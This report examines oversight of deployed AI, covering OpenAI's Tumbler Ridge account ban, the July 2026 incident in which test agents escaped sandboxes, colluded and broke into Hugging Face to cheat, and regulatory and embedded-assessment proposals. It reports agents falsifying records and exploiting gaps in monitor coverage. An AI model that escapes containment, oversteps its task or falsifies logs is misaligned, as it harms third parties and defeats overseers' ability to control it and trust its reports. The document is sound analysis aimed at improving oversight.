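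In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police. *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (Turki, 2026) reports that the company promised to tighten its safety measures and set up a direct channel to the police. The family of a seriously injured girl sued OpenAI for negligence. In September, British Columbia also sued the company in California.

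Reporting every such account could send the police many harmless people's names. Suppose a service bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of their owners later attack someone. The police would get 5,000 names for each attacker. Many would belong to novelists, or to angry people who would never hurt anyone, and a police visit could harm some of them. Reporting only the most alarming tenth would reduce this to 500 names per attacker, provided that both attackers were in that tenth. A lower reporting threshold might have led the police to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but one case isn't enough to determine where the threshold should be.

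### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access. Some of them got out, cooperated with each other and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to try to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot".

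OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. The table is based on that account and on the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date | What came to light | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
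| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after agents overloaded a shared service | Responders took the service offline and cancelled the agents' access to it, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Responders stopped the tests, linked them to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed this on 21 July |

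The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, after the second alert about agents in hacking tests and before the third. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face did not know at the time who was responsible.

OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the hacking tests where this incident happened. The company had concentrated them on coding agents and some training runs. The coverage of more than 99.9% it reported in March was accurate for coding traffic but did not include these tests. A coverage figure is useful only if readers know which activity it leaves out. The hacking tests arguably needed monitoring most, because OpenAI had switched off other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

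OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. But OpenAI improved the monitors after studying the incident, which makes that same incident easier to catch. An earlier alert would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, responders correctly traced an alert to the test but let the test continue. OpenAI now requires staff to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a serious alert, and it slowed some research while it strengthened its controls.

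OpenAI also found an earlier warning sign when it reviewed the reasoning from one of the main model's training runs, where serious unauthorised communication between agents had increased as training continued. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. A company with limited computing for monitors could therefore start by monitoring agents that are stuck on tasks that may be impossible.

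### The outside investigation

At OpenAI's invitation, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company investigating what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. According to OpenAI, others refused.

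The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, which was too much to read themselves. They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The objection to having a model judge copies of itself therefore also applied to the investigation.

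METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, partly because other agents had approved it.

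Sol also made ordinary mistakes. One analysis left out a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have covered so much material in the time available, and without AI the investigators would have understood far less of the incident. These findings partly support the critic of OpenAI's internal monitor. A monitor that accepts the explanations it finds in a transcript can mislead its human readers even if it is not trying to collude.

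Agents had deliberately falsified the record of an action in more than 7% of the transcripts. These were small experiments and easy to spot. METR found no sign that agents had succeeded in changing their transcripts afterwards, though it could not rule this out. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to fully reconcile with the falsified transcripts unless the two findings refer to different logs. A company can reduce this risk by keeping records on systems its agents cannot reach.

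METR did not assess OpenAI's response. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary under the same title that the agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. The claim that current monitors would have given a day's warning therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### An incident at a safety institute

UK AISI has also had agents act against real people in its own hacking tests. On 23 October 2026, it published an analysis of why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned *supply-chain attack*, which means tampering with something the target depends on, such as a piece of software.

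Like OpenAI, the institute strengthened monitoring of its hacking tests after agents acted outside them. Developers and institutes will probably always need some tests with fewer safeguards, because they can't measure how capable a model is if it is prevented from attacking anything. A monitor that only observes and alerts can run during such a test without lowering the model's score, although the model may behave differently if it is told about the monitor or detects it.

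### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

Companies choose most of what outsiders learn about their monitors. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had also still not disclosed everything about the July attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Companies can have good reasons to withhold information. In its programme for outside researchers, Anthropic shared most of the rule violations that the studies revealed, but it altered or removed categories describing how users had got around its safeguards, affecting less than 5% of the categories in each study.

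Even an outside investigation depends on the company's cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

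Missed cases become public mainly when they cause visible harm. Few people outside OpenAI would have heard of the account it banned in June 2025 without the shooting. The Hugging Face attack became known because the victim noticed and announced it. If a monitor missed a fraud and the victims never learned that AI was involved, the miss would probably remain unknown, even to the developer. The public record of successes is also incomplete, since a company has little reason to announce every routine ban.

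A single incident is also weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. If one serious incident occurs in a given amount of testing, standard statistical methods put the plausible average for that amount of testing between about 0.03 and 5.6 incidents, a range of more than 200-fold. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face count as one case for estimating how often such an attack happens, because they shared methods and gave each other tasks, so their decisions were not independent.

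## What regulators can see and the AI tools they already use

Laws in the European Union and California now require AI companies to disclose certain information to regulators, and a similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. These laws provide for documents, incident reports and, in the EU, access to models for testing, but none gives regulators a continuous view of what deployed models are doing.

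### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for *general-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and another for AI systems with particular uses. The heaviest duties in the second set apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan.

The high-risk rules come closest to requiring monitoring. Companies that sell high-risk systems must design them to allow human oversight and to log events automatically. They must keep the logs for at least six months and hand them over to an authority that gives reasons for its request. They must also track how a system performs after release and report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) describes this reporting as a way to detect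 risks early.

Hardly any of this has practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules on oversight and logs because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are safety parts in products such as lifts and toys. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties to monitor systems after release and report incidents, but these cover only high-risk systems, so they will have little effect until the rules defining such systems apply. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for companies' monitoring plans.

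Even then, these rules will not cover most chatbots. The assistant that wrote the bank letter was a general writing tool and probably would not count as high-risk, so no authority could use the rules to get its logs.

### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission ask a developer for its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly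 after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to get the source code, the model's *weights* (the numbers it learned in training) and the servers that host it. They can have as much access as the developer's own staff, and the European Commission can make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

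The Commission has to request access for a particular evaluation, with a stated purpose and a deadline. Evaluators can test a model's capabilities and safeguards, but the weights contain no record of what the model has done for its users. The hosting servers may hold such records, though the Commission can only request access that suits the evaluation's objectives.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office a more direct way to get those records. The office now has sole authority over most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, including ChatGPT, and over AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates these powers from 2 August 2026. Officials can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and retain data. They can also enter its premises in the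 EU, copy records and question staff. A company that refuses risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or up to $5 million a day for a company with annual turnover of $36.5 billion.

Officials could therefore obtain interaction records relevant to a suspected breach. However, the AI Act imposes few duties on ordinary chatbots, so there are few ways for them to breach it. One new duty does involve monitoring. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble to the Omnibus lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard and says providers are expected to correct misuse that they observe or that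 others report. The provider of an image generator now has a legal reason to monitor how people use it, and the AI Office has a reason to ask how well that monitoring works.

Many developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps them show that they comply with the rules on general-purpose models. As Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, signatories whose models pose the most serious risks must send the AI Office a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. They must update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, though the developer largely decides whether a change is material. They must also report serious incidents throughout the model's life.

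### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, these larger developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. All covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

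The public will see little of this. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed the internal risk assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised incident totals in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027. Kwon and Casper found its provisions on internal use nearly identical to California's, but the act allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. California has no register, so its officials have to work out which companies its law covers.

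| Rules | What the regulator can receive | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Documents, answers to questions, access for evaluations | In force |
| AI Act, systems under the AI Office | Explanations, access to the system, stored data, inspections | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs, monitoring plans, reports of serious incidents | Little practical effect before December 2027 or August 2028 |
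| California's SB 53 | Summaries of internal risk, incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Registration, summaries of internal risk, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed, due to take effect in January 2027 |

### Would a regulator have heard about recent incidents?

California's definition of a critical safety incident is so narrow that the Tumbler Ridge shooting would almost certainly fall outside it. The shooter killed eight people, while a catastrophic risk under the law involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage. The law also lists what the model must have done, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and the list does not include conversations about gun violence.

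The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case, and a lawyer could reasonably argue either side. It caused no known deaths or injuries, so the most relevant category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Some agents falsified records, but deception qualifies only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to make them deceive the company.

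A high threshold keeps officials from being overwhelmed by minor reports, but they won't learn from these reports how many accounts a company bans, how often its agents exceed their instructions, or whether either number is rising. Officials could use those figures to spot a developing problem before anyone is hurt.

### Models used only inside companies

When a company releases a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. A model used only inside the company produces none of this public evidence, even though it may have fewer safeguards and more access to important systems. Kwon and Casper looked for gaps in how four sets of rules cover internal use and found gaps in all four.

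It is often unclear when the rules apply. The AI Act covers a system that a company puts into service for its own use, which seems to include internal deployment, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. California and New York require large developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a developer could treat a model that writes most of its code as still in testing.

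Internal models can also change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes daily through February while connecting it to new tools. By March it may be much more capable than it was in January, although no single change looked important enough to disclose. The next quarterly summary should reflect the added capability, but the regulator receives only the summary and cannot independently check it against the underlying tests.

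The most basic problem is that regulators can't ask about a system they don't know about. In the EU, a developer's detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market. For a model that never reaches the market, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data in real time.

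Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI used methods from aviation and nuclear safety to analyse AI companies' internal coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that public documents name nobody responsible for two of the duties in SB 53, assessing catastrophic risk and filing the quarterly summaries. The documents name a role that can approve a model for temporary use before an audit is complete, but no role that can withdraw that approval. The researchers relied on published descriptions, so companies may have assigned these jobs privately.

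They also describe how monitoring can weaken through decisions that seem sensible at the time. For example, staff may delete a monitoring rule because it has never flagged anything real, even though a rule aimed at very rare harm can be expected to go years without a true flag. A regulator who reads a quarterly summary is unlikely to notice that the rule is gone.

### The regulators' staff and budgets

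The preamble to the Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough money, equipment and permanent expert staff to do its work within a reasonable time. The office had about 125 staff in 2025. If all of them only read conversations, at 500 a day each, they would get through 62,500 a day, or one in 16,000 of the billion that ChatGPT may handle each day.

UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. It has tested many of the leading models and has some of the strongest technical expertise of any government body, but it has no legal power to demand access, so it tests models by agreement with developers. The AI Office, by contrast, has strong legal powers but little experience so far in using them.

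In their investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of the company's models in six days. At that price, a regulator running 20 such investigations a year would spend $8 million on the models alone, roughly a tenth of UK AISI's budget. The regulator might also prefer not to investigate a company with that company's own model.

The AI Office can appoint outside experts, and it can recover its costs from companies that break the rules. When choosing experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, the Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence but could exclude some of the people who know these models best, because evaluation groups often work with developers.

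### How UK regulators use AI

Regulators have started using AI in their own work, mostly to read documents and check websites. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four UK regulators coordinate, reviewed these uses in June 2026. Lagonsin (2026) describes the findings in *UK regulators expand generative AI use in oversight*.

The Competition and Markets Authority has built agents that go through online services as a customer would, recording prices, prompts and design choices at each step. They look for practices such as adding fees late in a purchase or falsely claiming that a product is about to sell out. The authority has since opened investigations into eight businesses and sent advisory letters to 100 others. These figures show that the agents can produce usable leads, but not how many breaches they miss or how many of their findings staff reject.

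The Financial Conduct Authority ran a pilot on "sludge", meaning design that makes it needlessly hard to do something like cancel a subscription. Language models acted as different customers and did much of the checking that staff would otherwise do by clicking through the sites. But the models sometimes misread pages, and staff still had to verify their results. According to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*, the authority's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested in a draft speech from October that agents could also help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists kept the difficult judgements.

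Several of the regulators test such tools before adopting them. Staff write questions, prepare correct answers from source documents and set a pass mark. Lagonsin notes that this takes a lot of time. It would take even longer for a tool that monitors AI models for misuse, because a regulator with no access to real interactions would have few known cases to test it on.

### What financial supervisors have adopted

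Financial supervisors have more experience with *supervisory technology*, the software that regulators use to collect and analyse data about the firms they oversee. Fernández, Charnay and colleagues, writing for S&P Global, report on a 2025 survey of 148 of these authorities. Only 2% had generative AI in sustained use, 16% had deployed it to a limited extent, 16% were running pilots, 30% were exploring it and 36% considered it not yet applicable to their work. In a separate survey, 30% of financial firms described their own deployment as complete.

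Older kinds of AI, such as software that classifies text or looks for unusual transactions, are further along. Of the 390 supervisory tools in one catalogue, 304 use AI. Of those 304, 61% are in service and the rest are prototypes or trials. The catalogue belongs to a company that also helped write the article, and it doesn't show how well the tools work.

Most of the examples are tools that help staff review material they already have. Italy's securities regulator, CONSOB, uses software to look for misleading environmental claims in green bond documents. The software cut the time for an analysis from four hours to ten minutes. At one central bank, an agent that identifies risks at supervised firms reduced a week's review to less than a day. The AI Office could use similar tools to help read developers' safety reports without needing new legal powers, but the tools would not reveal anything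 the developers had left out.

Fewer tools monitor activity as it happens. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, compares social media posts with trading in more than 70,000 assets to detect manipulation in near real time. South Korea's financial regulator detects telephone scams with a system trained on data from about 130 financial institutions. The system uses *federated learning*, in which each institution trains a shared model on its own data and passes on the resulting changes to the model, so the data never has to leave the institution. In early December, Davis (2026) reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that agencies were using AI to monitor market exposures and communication.

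The survey also gives a reason to doubt that regulators could soon run monitors for AI models. About 54% of the supervisors said they lacked the capability to assess AI tools and models. Fernández and colleagues identify data as the main bottleneck, because supervisors generally lack the detailed, real-time data that private firms have. This problem is worse for AI regulators.

### Stock market surveillance as a precedent

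US securities trading is probably the fullest example of regulators using software to watch an entire industry. After share prices suddenly collapsed and recovered one afternoon in May 2010, officials needed almost five months to publish a full account. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the industry to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. Brokers started reporting to it in 2020.

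Brokers and exchanges must report every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options to a central database by the next morning. Each record has the same fields, including a precise time and a code for the customer. The database can receive hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers under the SEC's supervision, runs programs that search the data for signs of manipulation.

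A trader who wants to sell 500 shares at a better price might place large orders to buy the same share, which makes demand look strong, then sell the 500 shares as the price rises and cancel the buy orders a second later. This is called *spoofing* and is illegal. The orders may go through different brokers, none of which can see the whole pattern, but it is visible in the combined records. The program raises an alert, and an analyst decides whether to ask the brokers for an explanation. FINRA has about 4,000 employees for all its work, including inspections of brokers, so software has to do nearly all of the initial review of the records.

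The number of records therefore does not prevent a regulator from watching AI models. ChatGPT's users send perhaps 4.4 billion messages a day, a small fraction of what the trading database can take in. Analysing a message takes more computing than analysing a trading record, because a program can compare prices and times with simple arithmetic but needs a language model to interpret a conversation. But at Clio's 2024 price, summarising a billion conversations would cost about $488,000, which a well-funded regulator could afford at least occasionally.

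The legal and practical differences matter more. No law requires AI companies to give regulators records of their interactions, and there is no common format for those records. One company's logs might include an agent's chain of thought while another's contain only its actions. Regulators can also compare reports of a trade from the exchange and the brokers on both sides, but for a conversation they would often have only the company's copy.

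Manipulation is also easier to recognise in trading records than misuse is in chats. A spoofer commits the offence by placing and cancelling orders, so the evidence is all in the trading records. When a user asks a model to write a polite letter from a bank, the letter is fraudulent only if a fraudster sends it, and the chat may not show who the user is or what they do with it.

People also have much stronger reasons to object to a database of conversations than to one of trades, because conversations can contain medical worries, family disputes and legal problems. Even for trades, privacy concerns led the SEC in 2025 to drop the requirement to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth.

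The rules on brokers' messages may be a better guide for chats. US brokers must store their staff's business emails and chats, generally for three years, and supervise them, often with software that flags suspicious messages. Regulators can ask for messages when they have a reason, but they don't receive a copy of everything. However, those rules cover employees who know their firm keeps their work messages, and someone asking a chatbot about a divorce hasn't accepted anything comparable.

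The trading precedent is more useful for agents. When an agent sends a payment, deletes a file or logs in to another company's server, the action is distinct and happens at a definite time, so a company could report it in a standard form without including the surrounding conversation. The other party often has a record of it too. Hugging Face, for example, had evidence of the July break-in on its own systems before it knew whose agents were responsible.

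## Proposals for monitoring on behalf of the public

Several groups have proposed ways for governments or independent organisations to check on deployed models without waiting for a company to report an incident. The proposals differ most in how much an outside body would see, from a few totals to almost any record a company holds.

### Shared statistics

Stein and colleagues want governments to collect figures from AI companies and combine them with information from other sources. They call this *interconnected post-deployment monitoring*, which means linking different kinds of evidence about models in use, then linking that evidence to specific measures that reduce a risk. The companies would run the monitoring tools, keep the conversations, and give governments only totals.

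Suppose banks report 3,000 cases of letter fraud in a month, up from 2,000. Officials ask three AI companies what share of requests concern letters from banks. The share is steady at two of them and has tripled at the third, so officials ask that company about its fraud classifier. If the company tightens the classifier and the banks' figure falls, that is some evidence that the change helped. The banks could not have known where the letters came from, and the company needed their reports to learn whether anyone lost money.

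Stein and colleagues think governments should lead because most monitoring of AI's effects comes from civil society groups with limited capacity, and companies have little incentive to share what they know. The closest thing to a trial is Anthropic's 2026 programme for outside researchers. It showed that a company can share such figures, but also that outsiders have trouble noticing when a category is misleading.

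The figures may be biased because they come from companies that want to look good. Linking them to other records, such as those held by banks, partly addresses this, because banks have no reason to flatter an AI company. Linking doesn't help with very rare harms, though, because something that happens in one conversation in 10 million will not show up in a table of percentages.

### Public indicators of behaviour

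Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose tracking patterns in what a model produces over time. An institution would record features of the outputs, such as their number and structure, and use them to calculate four kinds of indicator:

- sudden changes in the volume of output
- repeated use of the same templates or arguments
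- invented personas that persist across many interactions
- similar material that appears on several platforms

Software would compare each indicator with its usual level. People would review anything unusual, decide what to do and record their decision. For example, an organisation might discover that its writing assistant gives documents from unrelated teams the same narrative structure, which no team would notice by reading only its own.

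The institution would not need the model's weights or internal logs, and it would not track individual users. That protects privacy but makes the indicators hard to interpret. Forty nearly identical bank letters could come from one fraudster or from forty branches of a bank, and without account information nobody can tell which. Skumanich and Kim accept that the indicators are not proof of misuse and intend them only to prompt questions. That is enough for slow changes, such as growing dependence on a tool, but somebody with access to the accounts would still have to investigate fraud.

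The design is conceptual, so its false alarm rate is unknown. It also doesn't remove the privacy problem entirely, because software has to read the outputs to recognise a repeated argument, even if it stores only a summary.

### Evaluators inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these assessments cover, among other things, the monitoring of a company's internal agents.

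Evaluators would first check coverage, for instance by sending test activity through the live system to see whether a monitor reads it. They would then check accuracy, and could verify Anthropic's reported figure that its monitors catch more than 80% of test cases. They could also check whether the monitors can read agents' reasoning, since reading it raised the average catch rate from 52% to 80% in METR's tests. Finally, they would check whether flags reach a reviewer in time to prevent harm. Anthropic acknowledges that it sometimes changes the filters in its review process without measuring how many real cases the new filters discard.

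Some gaps in monitoring records are hard for outsiders to notice. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, because some runs had ended early or their working environments had reset. Someone who received only the transcripts might have assumed they were complete.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about, including activity the monitors did not cover. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

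One of them, Apollo Research, describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the company's controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR has a preliminary agreement for another assessment of OpenAI's monitors. The other two are Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings.

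Apollo turns a developer's assurances into claims that evaluators can test. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose six claims about monitors, including that they cover every setting where the company uses its models internally, that they would detect an agent operating outside the company's control, and that they are themselves trusted. Trust matters because companies often build monitors from their own models. A single unmonitored setting disproves the coverage claim. The detection claim is harder to establish, because tests cover only the failures that someone has foreseen.

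The main criticism of the OpenAI pilots is that the company controls what the evaluators see. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

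Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's limits. Transluce staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, and OpenAI decides whether to grant more. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

However, Transluce can publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish something an employee said, unless it can establish the point independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Readers will learn where some of the gaps are, but they will learn least about internal models, which are already the hardest for outsiders to study.

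Developers have their own concerns that evaluators may learn trade secrets and that a court can demand evaluators' findings, as when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. They acknowledge that while assessments remain voluntary, companies that take part run legal risks that others avoid. This is a good argument for making assessments compulsory. Illinois' SB 315 partly does this by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

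One option is a clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings are published. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would give the public little reason to trust the results, because the worst findings would be the most likely to go unpublished.

Even an honest report goes out of date quickly because companies keep changing their monitors. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessments, with public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings do not influence a company's decisions.

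### Continuous supervision

Bank supervisors can read internal documents, question staff at any level and require a bank to change how it operates. *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* (Wills) proposes the same kind of supervision for AI developers. The law would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Developers would then send regular reports, and supervisors could ask for more whenever something worried them.

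Supervisors would also have discretion over how to respond. They might begin by passing good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Wills argues that this approach suits a fast-changing technology because the government can build expertise before it writes detailed rules.

A supervisor could receive an automated feed from a company's own monitors. Each hour, the company might send the number of interactions, the share that its monitors read, the number of flags at each severity level and the time staff took to review them. The feed would contain no conversations. The supervisor's software would look for sudden changes, such as a fall in coverage, and a person would call the company to ask why.

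The value of such a feed would depend on its level of detail. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so a feed that counted only their flags would have shown nothing unusual. A feed that listed monitoring coverage by type of activity would have shown zero for the hacking tests. It could also have included the earlier alerts from other security tools, though a supervisor might have accepted the explanation that they came from a test, as OpenAI's responders did.

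This kind of supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Assigning 20 people to each of six AI developers would take 120 people, nearly as many as the EU's entire AI Office had in 2025. Financial regulators often charge the firms they supervise for the cost.

Nobody has tried continuous supervision on AI developers, and its record in banking is mixed. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, supervisors had found serious problems there but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough, so better information alone would not have been enough to prevent the failure.

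Supervisors also depend on companies to select and organise most of what they read. The usual reply is that a company caught hiding something can expect a much more intrusive investigation, which gives it a reason to cooperate. This threat works only if the supervisor is willing to investigate and has enough staff to do it.

### Specialised oversight agents

Outside bodies will also need better tools. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) proposes training AI systems specifically to oversee other AI systems.

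One tool, Docent, takes a large set of transcripts and a rough description of a behaviour, such as flattering the user. It turns the description into detailed criteria for deciding whether a transcript shows the behaviour. Experts can then criticise the criteria, which is useful because people often disagree about what counts as flattery.

Transluce also trains *investigator agents* to find situations that make a model misbehave. An investigator writes a message, the model replies, and the investigator earns a reward if the reply meets the criteria. Most attempts to trigger a very rare behaviour earn nothing, so the investigator has little to learn from. Transluce therefore samples from a second model and uses the results to calculate a smoother reward, which gives credit for getting closer. One investigator found a situation in which a model encouraged a distressed simulated user to self-harm.

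This approach relies on harmful replies being hard to find but easy to recognise. A cruel remark is often easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a program, which even an expert may overlook.

An investigator needs access to the model but not to anyone's conversations, so a regulator could use one without raising the usual privacy concerns. However, it can show only what a model can do, not how often the model does it in real use. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations of a certain kind, and one in 50,000 real conversations is of that kind. The advice then appears in one conversation in 10 million, or 100 times a day on a service with a billion daily conversations. An outside tester can measure the first rate, but the second has to come from usage data, which is a practical reason to combine investigators with shared statistics. Transluce is also building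 simulated users to help estimate how often such behavior occurs, but the accuracy of the estimates will depend on how realistic the simulation is.

### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use the same language model to summarise a patient's stay, write consultation notes and prepare take-home instructions. Staff would normally monitor each application separately. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes grouping applications by the capability they rely on, which here is summarising.

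Pooling results could help when each team has only a small sample. Suppose the hospital expects ten in every 1,000 summaries to leave out something important, but three applications each produce 15 in 1,000. An application would produce 15 or more by chance about 8% of the time, so no single team has much reason to worry. Together, the three applications have 45 omissions instead of the expected 30, and 45 or more would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Kellogg and colleagues imagine a similar case in which staff trace the omissions to very long records and fix all three applications by shortening the input.

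Grouping can also hide problems. If one application had 20 omissions and the others had eight each, the total of 36 would be unremarkable, even though 20 in one application is a clear warning. Kellogg and colleagues expect the riskiest uses to need separate monitoring anyway, and a hospital could easily check both the grouped and the individual figures.

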